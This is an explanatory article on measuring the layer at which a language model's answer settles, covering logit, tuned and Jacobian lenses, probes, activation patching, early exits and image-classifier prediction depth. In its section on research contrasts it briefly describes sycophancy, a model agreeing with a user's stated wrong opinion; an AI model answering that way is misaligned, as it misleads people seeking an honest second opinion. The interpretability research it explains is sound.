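# Where in the network a decision settles, as evidence of how the model reached it

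## How a language model builds its next word layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It computes those probabilities in a fixed sequence of steps called layers, and researchers can decode a provisional answer after each one. The settling depth is the earliest layer from which the provisional answer stays the same as the final one. Several studies treat that depth as evidence of how the model reached its answer, such as whether it recalled a fact or guessed. Judging this evidence requires knowing what a layer does and why researchers can decode an answer from the middle of the network.

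### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Text enters the model in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, so the prompt "The capital of France is" has five. Rarer words take several. "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets beginners look inside such models.

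The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through its layers. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, came in several sizes, from 12 layers to 48, and the largest used vectors of 1,600 numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Because models differ so much in their number of layers, researchers often give depth as a fraction of the total. The hidden state of a position in the text is its vector after a given layer. The France prompt has five hidden states after every layer, and the one to watch is the last, at "is", because the model's next word comes from there.

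Each layer begins with its attention heads, small units that work in parallel (GPT-2's smallest version has twelve per layer). Each head copies information from some positions in the text to others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call moving information the fundamental action of a head. A position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state at "is" holds little beyond the word itself and its place in the sentence, so some head has to copy information from "France" to that position before the model can produce the right city.

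The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention moves and combines information across positions and the MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. This division is a rule of thumb and has exceptions.

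After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next one.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed this process through the smallest GPT-2, whose layers they number 0 to 11. They filled 15 prompt templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries and decoded the hidden state at the last position after each layer. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They traced the appearance of the country's name mainly to two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, that attend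 to the name and carry it to the end of the prompt. A late MLP sublayer then adds a component that shifts the hidden state toward the capital.

### Why an answer is readable before the last layer

Decoding a half-finished hidden state works because a layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and F is everything the next layer's heads and MLP compute. Each layer has its own F, and the attention part also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions. The resulting running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer removes it.

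Following the sum up to the last layer L gives

h(L) = h(l) + (everything the layers after l add).

The unembedding is a matrix, so the final logits are the sum of the logits from h(l) and the logits from what the remaining layers add. This is slightly inexact because a normalization step rescales the vector before the unembedding. Applying the unembedding to h(l) is known as the logit lens. The paper *What do your logits know?* (2026) defines the result as the model's prediction assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream.

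Suppose that after some layer the logit for "France" is 12 and the logit for "Paris" is 9, so the provisional answer is "France". If the remaining layers add 1 to "France" and 6 to "Paris", the final answer is "Paris", by 15 to 13. The settling depth is the layer at which "Paris" takes a lead that it never loses again. But "Paris" may have been gaining for several layers before that, and the top-ranked answer would not have shown it. There is a hint of this in GPT-2. When Lv and colleagues decoded what the layer-9 head produces from the hidden state at the country's name, they found correct capitals among the top five tokens, although at that layer the country still led at the end of the prompt.

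### The 2020 post on GPT-2

The equation lets us multiply a middle hidden state by the unembedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will make sense. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and yield gibberish at every layer but the last. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist discovered that GPT-2 does yield intelligible results before the last layer, and in 2020 published *interpreting GPT*, the post that gave the logit lens its name.

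The post shows GPT-2's top guess at each layer as it processes the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, and somewhere in the middle the model reached a "pretty good guess" that the remaining layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", but the model settled on a comma. The right word was "billion", so the early guess was arguably better.

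The author suggested that two features of GPT-2 might explain why this works. Each layer only adds to the vector, so it can easily leave most of the vector unchanged, which keeps the layers in a common format. Training also penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The author also noted a problem with this explanation. One would expect the input token to fade gradually from the readings, but it vanished almost at once, after the first layer.

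A second test in the post is more relevant to settling depth. The text began with a sentence about how people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter. The next sentence opened with "Other times, when people say plasma", repeating a phrase from the first. The test was to find the layer at which the model predicted "plasma" in this second sentence. The model only had to copy the word from the earlier phrase, and it got the word right, but "plasma" became its top prediction only in the very last layers. This case, which is as old as the method, is evidence against treating late settling as a sign of hard thinking.

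### From depth to process

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the same readings to describe how a model recalls a fact. Their prompt asked for the capital of Poland, after one worked example about France. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the reading was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. They saw this switch from subject to answer across several tasks and in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, at a similar fraction of each model's depth, and called it a processing signature. They called the phase after the switch saturation, and described it as the model recognizing that it has solved the problem and no longer updating.

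That description goes further than the measurement, which shows only that the top-ranked token no longer changes. Later layers can still affect the prediction. For example, Lv and colleagues found that the final layer of the models they studied suppresses the correct answer somewhat, but not enough to displace it. Merullo and colleagues still had good grounds for seeing a process behind the pattern, since they also took the update that produced "Warsaw", inserted it into unrelated text about China, and saw "Beijing" rise. They hoped such signatures might one day help detect unwanted behaviour while a model runs.

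Many later studies drop the intervention and only read a provisional answer at each layer. They record the layer at which this answer stops changing and treat that layer as a sign of how the model produced the answer. The intuition is that some ways of producing an answer need more steps of computation than others, and each step takes up layers.

The layer at which an answer appears to settle depends partly on the method used to measure it. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Ma and Wolfinger (2026) found in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the logit lens decodes "Paris" around layer 24 or 25 of 32, while a different decoding method does so by layer 6. Inferring from that layer how the model reached the answer is riskier still, because even if memorized answers tend to settle early, other answers may too.

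Researchers have applied the inference mainly to three contrasts, and in each, the model can produce identical text in both cases.

A model might name a country's capital by recalling the stored fact or by guessing the country's best-known city. Both methods give Paris for France, but for Australia recall gives Canberra and guessing gives Sydney. A reader who has only seen the model's answer about France can't know which answer it will give about Australia.

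A model that solves an exam problem may have reasoned its way to the answer, or it may have memorized the solution from its training data. Its exam score is a good guide to how it will do on unpublished problems only if it worked out the answers itself.

A sycophantic answer, unlike an honest one, follows the user's stated opinion when the model would otherwise have given a different and usually correct answer. Someone who writes "I think it's Lyon, am I right?" wants a second opinion, and the model's agreement is useless if it would have agreed with anything.

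Lincroft and colleagues note that people base their understanding of a language model on its surface behaviour and then struggle to predict where it will fail. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation is more output from the same model. This is why a number measured inside the network is appealing.

### What a hidden state contains and what the model uses

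Internal measurements can also mislead, because decoding information from a hidden state does not show that the rest of the network uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, treats its logit lens readings as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

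A model can also depend on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token. In the "plasma" example, the network must have kept some trace of the word all along to copy it at the end, even though the earlier top guesses showed no sign of it.

The standard way to find out what a model uses is activation patching, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one state, such as the hidden state at one position after one layer, with the saved version. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that state carried information about the landmark that later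 layers use. If the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere or the change was too small to matter. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of which states affect the output.

An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20, in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied the same state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone who relied on the top-ranked token would have concluded that the state specified a country.

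Patching can also mislead. Copying a state into a run that normally ends in "Rome" tests whether the state is sufficient to produce "Paris", while corrupting it in a run that normally ends in "Paris" tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a state can be one without being the other. Some networks have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the usual head looked much less important than it was.

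The hidden state after layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 20 have added, so if a patch there changes the answer, that does not show that layer 20 itself produced the information that changed it. A patch also tests only the difference between its two prompts. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum finds the parts of the network that handle the landmark but misses those that make the answer a city, because both runs share them. A test for sycophancy would therefore need two prompts that differ only in the opinion the user states.

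## How the settling depth is measured

Measuring settling depth requires a readout, which turns the hidden state after each layer into a provisional answer, and a rule for deciding when that answer has settled. Changing either one can shift the measured depth by a third of the network or more, even with the same model and prompt. The main readouts are the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes trained on labelled examples, and early exits built into a model during training. A newer one, the Jacobian lens, appeared in 2026.

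### The logit lens and its failures

The logit lens is the cheapest readout because it needs only the model's own weights. Write U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the normalization step that comes before it. The logits for a hidden state h are then

LogitLens(h) = U · norm(h)

Applying the unembedding at an earlier layer assumes that the remaining layers add nothing and that the hidden state is already in the format the unembedding requires.

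The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on several other families of open models. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For "The capital of France is", the lens would then show "is" at the last position through most of the network, and "Paris" would appear to take over late because of the lens.

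Even where the readings look sensible, they can be skewed. Belrose and colleagues averaged the final layer's predictions over a large sample of text, which gives each token an overall probability, and did the same with the lens's predictions at each layer. A lens that was merely less well informed than the final layer could still get these averages right. To compare them, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

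KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) · log₂(P(v)/Q(v))

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was between 4 and 5 bits. Roughly, 4 bits means the lens gives a typical token a sixteenth of the probability it should have. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

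Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the sequence of readings as a belief that the model revises on new evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the next revision. The bias also distorts the settling depth. If the lens gives a token too low a probability at every layer but the last few, that token will become the top prediction late regardless of what the model is doing, and a token given too high a probability will become the top prediction early.

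One cause is that the format of the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues measured the covariance of the hidden state (how its numbers vary together) at each layer of Pythia 12B and compared the layers. At layer 4, two dimensions with extreme values appear and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, layers are still steadily less alike the further apart they are. Across models, the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is the layer the unembedding is matched to.

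### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each hidden state into the final layer's format before decoding it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix A and a vector b. The vector b represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A converts the layer's format to the last layer's, which corrects for the drift between them.

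They train the translator for each layer by adjusting A and b to minimize

average over text of KL(final output ‖ TunedLens(h))

while the model itself stays frozen. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the target is whatever the model ends up predicting, right or wrong. This also gives the translator no incentive to learn facts the model doesn't know. Training starts from the plain logit lens and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The result was far less biased than the logit lens and worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and in causal tests the model mostly relied on the same features as the lens.

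The choice of lens can reverse a finding. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions and recorded the layer after which its top answer stopped changing. They also used saved copies of the model from earlier in training to find when its answer to each question became fixed. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between these two numbers was 0.585 with the tuned lens, meaning that questions learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers. With the logit lens, the correlation was −0.340, which implies the opposite. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

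Translators take a lot of compute to train for large models, because the number of entries in A is the square of the hidden state's width. Until recently nobody had trained them for models above 20 billion parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) restricts A to the identity matrix plus a small correction, which made it possible to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3. The lenses cover the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers as well as the residual stream.

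Pettyjohn and colleagues trained two lenses on GPT-2 Small, one in the ordinary way and one by their own method, with the same number of parameters. The two matched the model's output about equally well, with average divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but averaged over the layers, they agreed on the top-ranked token only 79% of the time. With the smaller corrections that Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend, agreement was 89% at the final layer and 57% at the first. Two good lenses can therefore disagree about the layer at which an answer first ranks top, particularly if that layer is an early one.

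A tuned lens can also show an answer before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, tested several lenses on a prompt that requires the model to think of Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until 58%, then "Mars", and then "red". On the same run, the tuned lens therefore puts the settling depth at least 20 percentage points earlier than the logit lens does.

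This happens because the translator is trained to predict the model's final output. If hidden states of a certain kind usually lead to "red", the translator can learn to output "red" for them, even if the model still has several steps left. That is fine for some purposes, since it shows when the final answer becomes predictable from the hidden state, but this may be well before the model has computed the answer.

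Gurnee and colleagues found that in about the first third of the layers, A is close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input. A reading from these layers therefore mostly reflects which tokens are likely in general. If the model's final answer is one of those tokens, it can look settled from the start.

### The Jacobian lens

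Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to read what a hidden state contains now, without predicting where it will lead. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry says how much one number in the final hidden state would change if one number in an earlier hidden state changed very slightly. They average these tables over many texts and over pairs of positions, always going from a position t to the same position or a later one, t′:

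J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike a translator, J is not trained towards a target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that it comes from the model's own local behaviour. J has to be computed first, but each reading then takes only a single matrix product, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand texts of 128 tokens each to compute J, though ten texts were enough to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate steps.

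*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, uses the concept of basketball to explain the difference between the two lenses. A trained lens gives the best prediction of what the model will represent at the end, given that it represents basketball now. That prediction includes associations the later layers haven't yet computed. The Jacobian lens estimates which words would become more likely if basketball were very slightly more prominent, a change too small to trigger the later processing. The reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and produce various false positives.

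On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". This is useful for seeing whether a model went through an intermediate step, but less useful for finding out when an answer settled, because the top-ranked word often isn't a candidate for the next word. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers and switched to the rest of the word only in the final ones. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than even the logit lens did, which the researchers consider desirable.

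*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical account that fits this, describing the readout as an expectation over the outputs the model anticipates, a mixture of upcoming tokens and important concepts. Barez and colleagues report that the most informative part of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lies between 38% and 92% of its depth. A last-change rule applied to this lens would place the settling point of many answers in the final few layers simply because the lens starts to show the next token there.

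### Probes trained on labels

Unlike the lenses above, a probe doesn't have to decode through the model's unembedding. Researchers collect examples with known labels, run them through the model, and train a separate classifier on the hidden states from each layer. A linear probe learns one set of weights per label and picks the label with the highest weighted sum. A k-nearest-neighbour probe stores the hidden states of the labelled examples instead of learning weights, and gives a new example the most common label among the k closest. Earlier research on image classifiers used this method to measure when a prediction settles.

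A probe can find information that isn't output-ready, such as the part of speech of a word the model has just read. But each question needs its own labelled dataset, and the probe may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. For example, the hidden state at "France" after the first layer contains little more than the word. A probe trained on enough country–capital pairs can learn to match this state with "Paris", and will then report the answer at layer 1, before the model has retrieved it. Testing the probe on countries left out of the training set would expose this, but many probing tasks use the same words in training and testing.

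In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a general check for whether a probe is memorizing its task. For a task such as tagging parts of speech, they give each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "run" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes with an extra nonlinear layer, and more selective.

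This check can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports on a probe that reached 74.48% on the random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, called selectivity, ranked the probe worst in the comparison, while another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that hidden states can't contain anything useful for a random task. They contain the word's identity, which alone determines the random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures both a probe's final accuracy and the effort it needs to learn the labels, and that depends less on how the probe is tuned.

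A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, on average by about 0.28 in a LLaMA model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

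When a probe is used to measure settling depth, its obvious shortcut is to rely on the identity of the words in the prompt, which early layers may preserve well. The probe's accuracy at an early layer therefore means little without a control at the same layer. Also unlike a lens, a probe trained on correct answers may predict the correct answer even when the model goes on to answer wrongly, in which case the probe's prediction never converges to the model's answer.

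### Early exits

Engineers arrived at the same measurement while trying to save computing time. If a model has its answer after layer 3, running the remaining layers is wasteful. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) trained models to produce usable answers at every layer. The usual training loss depends only on the final prediction. Their method, CALM, replaces it with a weighted sum of the losses at all layers. The weights rise with depth, so in an eight-layer model the first layer gets 1/36 of the total weight and the last gets 8/36.

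When the model generates text, it stops computing layers for a token as soon as a confidence score passes a threshold. Schuster and colleagues tried three scores: the difference in probability between the top two tokens, the similarity of the hidden state to the one a layer below, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's answer matches the final layer's. Later tokens need to attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, but these don't exist for layers that the model skipped, so CALM copies the last computed state to those layers.

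To measure how far stopping early could reduce computation at best, the researchers used an oracle with advance access to an eight-layer model's final answer, and stopped the model at the first layer whose prediction matched it. When summarizing news articles, the model used an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 when it used all eight layers.

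This model's early layers predicted the next word well because the researchers had trained them to, so the result doesn't show that language models usually settle on their next word after a fifth of their layers. Early exits of this kind require changing the model, and the depth they give applies to the changed model and can't show where an existing one settles.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without such training. Their oracle lets a model stop once its logits are similar enough to the final ones, with a threshold that keeps the accuracy loss to about five percentage points or less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.18%, and Qwen2-7B none. The best result was 7.26%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. CALM's oracle skipped about 81%. Part of that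 gap comes from CALM's training, and part from the stricter rule in the 2026 paper, since logits can keep changing long after the top token is fixed.

### When an answer counts as settled

Suppose a ten-layer model answers "Paris" to "The capital of France is", and a lens gives these invented readings:

| Layer | Top token | Divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.90 |
| 2 | the | 0.85 |
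| 3 | Paris | 0.48 |
| 4 | the | 0.80 |
| 5 | Lyon | 0.70 |
| 6 | Paris | 0.55 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.45 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.20 |
| 9 | Paris | 0.05 |
| 10 | Paris | 0 |

The simplest rule is first appearance, the earliest layer at which the top token equals the final answer, which here is layer 3. The CALM oracle uses this rule. It is the right choice for saving time, because a model that stops at layer 3 outputs "Paris" whatever layers 4 and 5 would have done. But it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The top token went back to "the" and then changed to "Lyon", so "Paris" at layer 3 may have been a fluke. The problem is worse for common words. If the final answer had been "the", the rule would have given layer 1, even if the lens shows "the" at layer 1 for every prompt.

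The last-change rule, which matches the general definition of settling depth, gives layer 6. Belrose and colleagues call this number the prediction depth, and Schuster and colleagues call the point where the decision settles a saturation event. Early flukes don't affect the result, but it is very sensitive to late ones. If "Lyon" had been slightly ahead of "Paris" at layer 9, the settling depth would have jumped to 10.

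A rank threshold is less strict, requiring only that the final answer enter the top few tokens, say the top three, and stay there. The table doesn't include the ranks needed to apply it, but if "Paris" was fifth at layer 2 and second at layers 4 and 5, it settles at layer 3. The idea goes back to *interpreting GPT*, which also plotted the rank of GPT-2's eventual answer at each layer. In most cases, the candidates had narrowed drastically by the middle layers, even where their order wasn't yet right.

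The divergence rules compare each layer's whole distribution with the final one, so they also reflect changes in confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence first falls below the threshold at layer 3, but it stays below only from layer 7 onward. This is one layer later than the last change in the top token, because "Paris" takes the lead and keeps it from layer 6, when the probabilities are still some way from their final values. The deep-thinking ratio, a measure of reasoning effort, uses a divergence threshold.

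Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. If we require the divergence to stay below 0.6, the answer settles at layer 6, and if we require 0.1, at layer 9. The same threshold also means different things for different divergences. KL divergence has no upper limit (*interpreting GPT* found values far above 30 in GPT-2) and changes if we swap the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits, like the invented numbers in the table.

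So one set of readings supports any answer from layer 3 to layer 9, and a study could describe the same token as settling early or late. Real models show the same kind of conflict. In gpt-oss-20b, Wei and colleagues found that the logits resembled the final ones from early on, while the set of the ten top-ranked tokens kept fluctuating, which they attributed to tokens with similar scores swapping places. This model settles early by its logits but later by its rankings. The mismatch was different in Qwen2-7B, where the logits bore little or even negative resemblance to the final ones through most of the network, although the overlap in top tokens was already growing in the later layers.

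### Comparing models with different numbers of layers

Layer 12 is the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but only a quarter of the way through the largest. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers puts both models on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the result depends on how the layers are numbered. Lv and colleagues number the twelve layers of GPT-2 from 0, so their layer 9 is the tenth layer. Its depth is 75% if the label is divided by twelve and 83% if the position is. A single layer is 8.3% of that model and 1.25% of an 80-layer one, so a shift of a few percentage points can be real in the larger model and impossible to detect in the smaller. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and relabel them from 0 to 100, so neighbouring readings are about four points apart.

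The more serious problem with a percentage is that models spread their work over their layers differently, even when they have the same number of layers. Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B both have 32, but in Wei and colleagues' measurements, Llama2's layers come to resemble its final output earlier and more smoothly, while Llama3's stay below moderate similarity for most of its depth and rise sharply near the end. Training alone can cause such a shift. In Pythia 12B, they saw similarity in the middle layers fall as training went on. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also came to resemble its final logits at later layers than the base version, which has the same architecture.

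Settling at 70% of the depth may be early for one model and late for another. Wei and colleagues found that the similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final one varied relatively little between inputs, and they regard this pattern as mainly a property of the model. Any difference between recalled and guessed answers has to show up on top of that pattern. The safest comparison is between prompts given to the same model, with the same readout and rule.

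## Image classifiers: hard and mislabelled examples settle late

Researchers first precisely defined settling depth for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "bird" or "airplane". In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) proposed that such a network effectively decides on easy images after a few layers and needs more layers for hard ones. They used the term "prediction depth" for the layer at which the network decides. Researchers who study language models later adopted both the term and the idea that a late decision indicates a hard example.

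### The definition and the design

Baldock and colleagues read each layer with a k-nearest-neighbour probe, so the 30 training images closest to an image at that layer vote on its label. The researchers placed probes along the whole network, from the raw input (layer 0) to the final softmax, and applied the last-change rule to them. The prediction depth of an image x is then

depth(x) = the smallest l such that probe i gives the network's final answer for every i ≥ l

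The definition uses the network's own answer and not the true one, so wrong answers have a depth too.

The depth at which an image settles depends heavily on the type of probe. The researchers also tried logistic regression, a linear probe, and it separated the whole training set after the first convolution. By that measure, every training image would have settled almost at once. A nearest-neighbour probe succeeds only when the network has moved an image close to others of its class, which takes more layers. So prediction depth measures when the network has grouped an image with its class, and a different probe might identify the class much earlier.

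They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a plain multilayer perceptron with seven hidden layers. The four datasets were Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photos in 10 and 100 classes). For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 models, each time holding out a different random 10% of the images, so about 25 models had not trained on any given image. This let them average out random variation between training runs and compare how the decision on an image settles when the network has seen its label and when it hasn't.

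### Early answers were more reliable

Images that settled at the input looked like typical members of their class, while those that settled at the end were confusing or mislabelled. The average depth at which images settled was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which roughly matches the order of difficulty a person would see in the tasks. Depths were also consistent across training runs and architectures, though VGG16's depths were closer to ResNet18's than to the perceptron's.

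When the prediction for a held-out image settled in an early layer, the network was more likely to classify the image correctly, and retrained networks were more likely to give the same answer. Baldock and colleagues measured this agreement as the share of models that chose the most common answer for an image. The lowest share they observed fell roughly linearly as predictions settled in later layers. The depth at which a prediction settled in one model also predicted the agreement among 24 others.

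For some images, however, one model after another settled early on the same incorrect class. Early settling suggests that another training run would give the same answer, which is usually, but not always, correct.

The network also tended to learn early-settling images sooner, meaning that its answers for them stopped changing at an earlier training step. It classified these images by wider output margins (the gap between the two highest logits) and wider input margins (the size of the smallest change to the image that would flip the answer). For VGG16 on CIFAR10, the depth at which an image settled had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin, with both margins on a log scale.

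### Random labels and three kinds of difficulty

In most of these comparisons, hard images differ from easy ones in many ways at once. In one experiment, researchers avoided this by giving random labels to a randomly chosen 40% of the CIFAR10 training images, so the relabelled images looked no different on average from the rest. They then trained VGG16 until it had learned the random labels.

Early in training, the network classified a mislabelled bird as a bird, and it learned the false label only later. The probes showed the same order across the layers of the finished network. In the earlier layers, a mislabelled bird's neighbours were mostly birds, and the false label became the most common among its neighbours only in later layers.

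This is good evidence that memorized false labels settle late in such networks, but it doesn't show that memorized answers in general do. To output a false label, the network has to override everything the image has in common with its true class, which it doesn't have to do when the memorized answer is correct.

Baldock and colleagues distinguished three kinds of difficult image by comparing the depth at which an image settles when it is held out with the depth when it is in the training set. An image that "looks like a different class" settles early when held out, nearly always on the wrong answer, but late in training, when the network has to learn its given label. Mislabelled images behave this way, and so do birds photographed in flight against a blue sky, which the network classifies as airplanes. An image that is "ambiguous unless the label is given", such as an ostrich, settles late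 when held out and early in training. Images that are "ambiguous" settle late in both cases and tend to be unclear photographs or members of rare subgroups. Easy images, such as small garden birds, settle early in both.

For the 100 images that were most clearly of the ostrich kind, ResNet18's final answer was right only 25% of the time, while the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. The network had grouped most of these images correctly by layer 4, then misclassified them in its final answer. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers picked the images. An image qualified only if, when it was in the training set, a vote among its neighbours gave the true class from an early layer on, so an early probe was likely to do well on it. Picking such images also requires their labels, so this approach can't be used directly on new images.

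### Changing the depth without changing the images

If decisions with wide margins settle early, decisions in a network with tiny margins should settle late. To test this, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on 4,096 CIFAR10 images to tell horses from deer, and made two changes to the training.

One was the loss. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding the network for greater confidence even after it has the right answer. They replaced it with a hinge loss with zero margin:

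loss = sum over wrong classes j of max(0, z(j) − z(correct))

Here z is a logit. The loss drops to zero as soon as the correct class is ahead, by however little, so nothing pushes the network to widen its lead. The other change was to the optimizer. Noisy training on small batches with a high learning rate tends to produce wide margins, so they used the full dataset at every step and a very low learning rate. They tried each change alone and then both together:

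| Loss | Training steps | Accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches, high rate | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Full dataset, low rate | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small batches, high rate | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Full dataset, low rate | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

With both changes, the probes were barely more accurate than in an untrained network until the last few layers, where they suddenly classified the training images well. None of the other three networks did this. All four had the same architecture and used the same horse and deer images. The way a network is trained can therefore make its decisions settle late, even when the images are no harder.

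It is much less clear that the small margin caused the late settling. The network that settled late was also much worse at the task, on which guessing gives 50%. The network in the third row didn't settle late, even though its margin was over 250 times smaller than the first network's. The researchers write that "many unknowns" may contribute, and that they are only reporting the intervention and its outcome.

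The result is one more reason to compare depths only within one model, but even there, the margin between answers can affect depth. Under the last-change rule, an answer that barely beats its rival is more likely to settle late, because any layer can overturn a narrow lead. A language model asked to name a colour might settle late because "red" and "blue" are nearly tied, which wouldn't make the question hard. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sensibly uses prediction depth only to measure difficulty for the model, and measures difficulty in the data and for human annotators separately.

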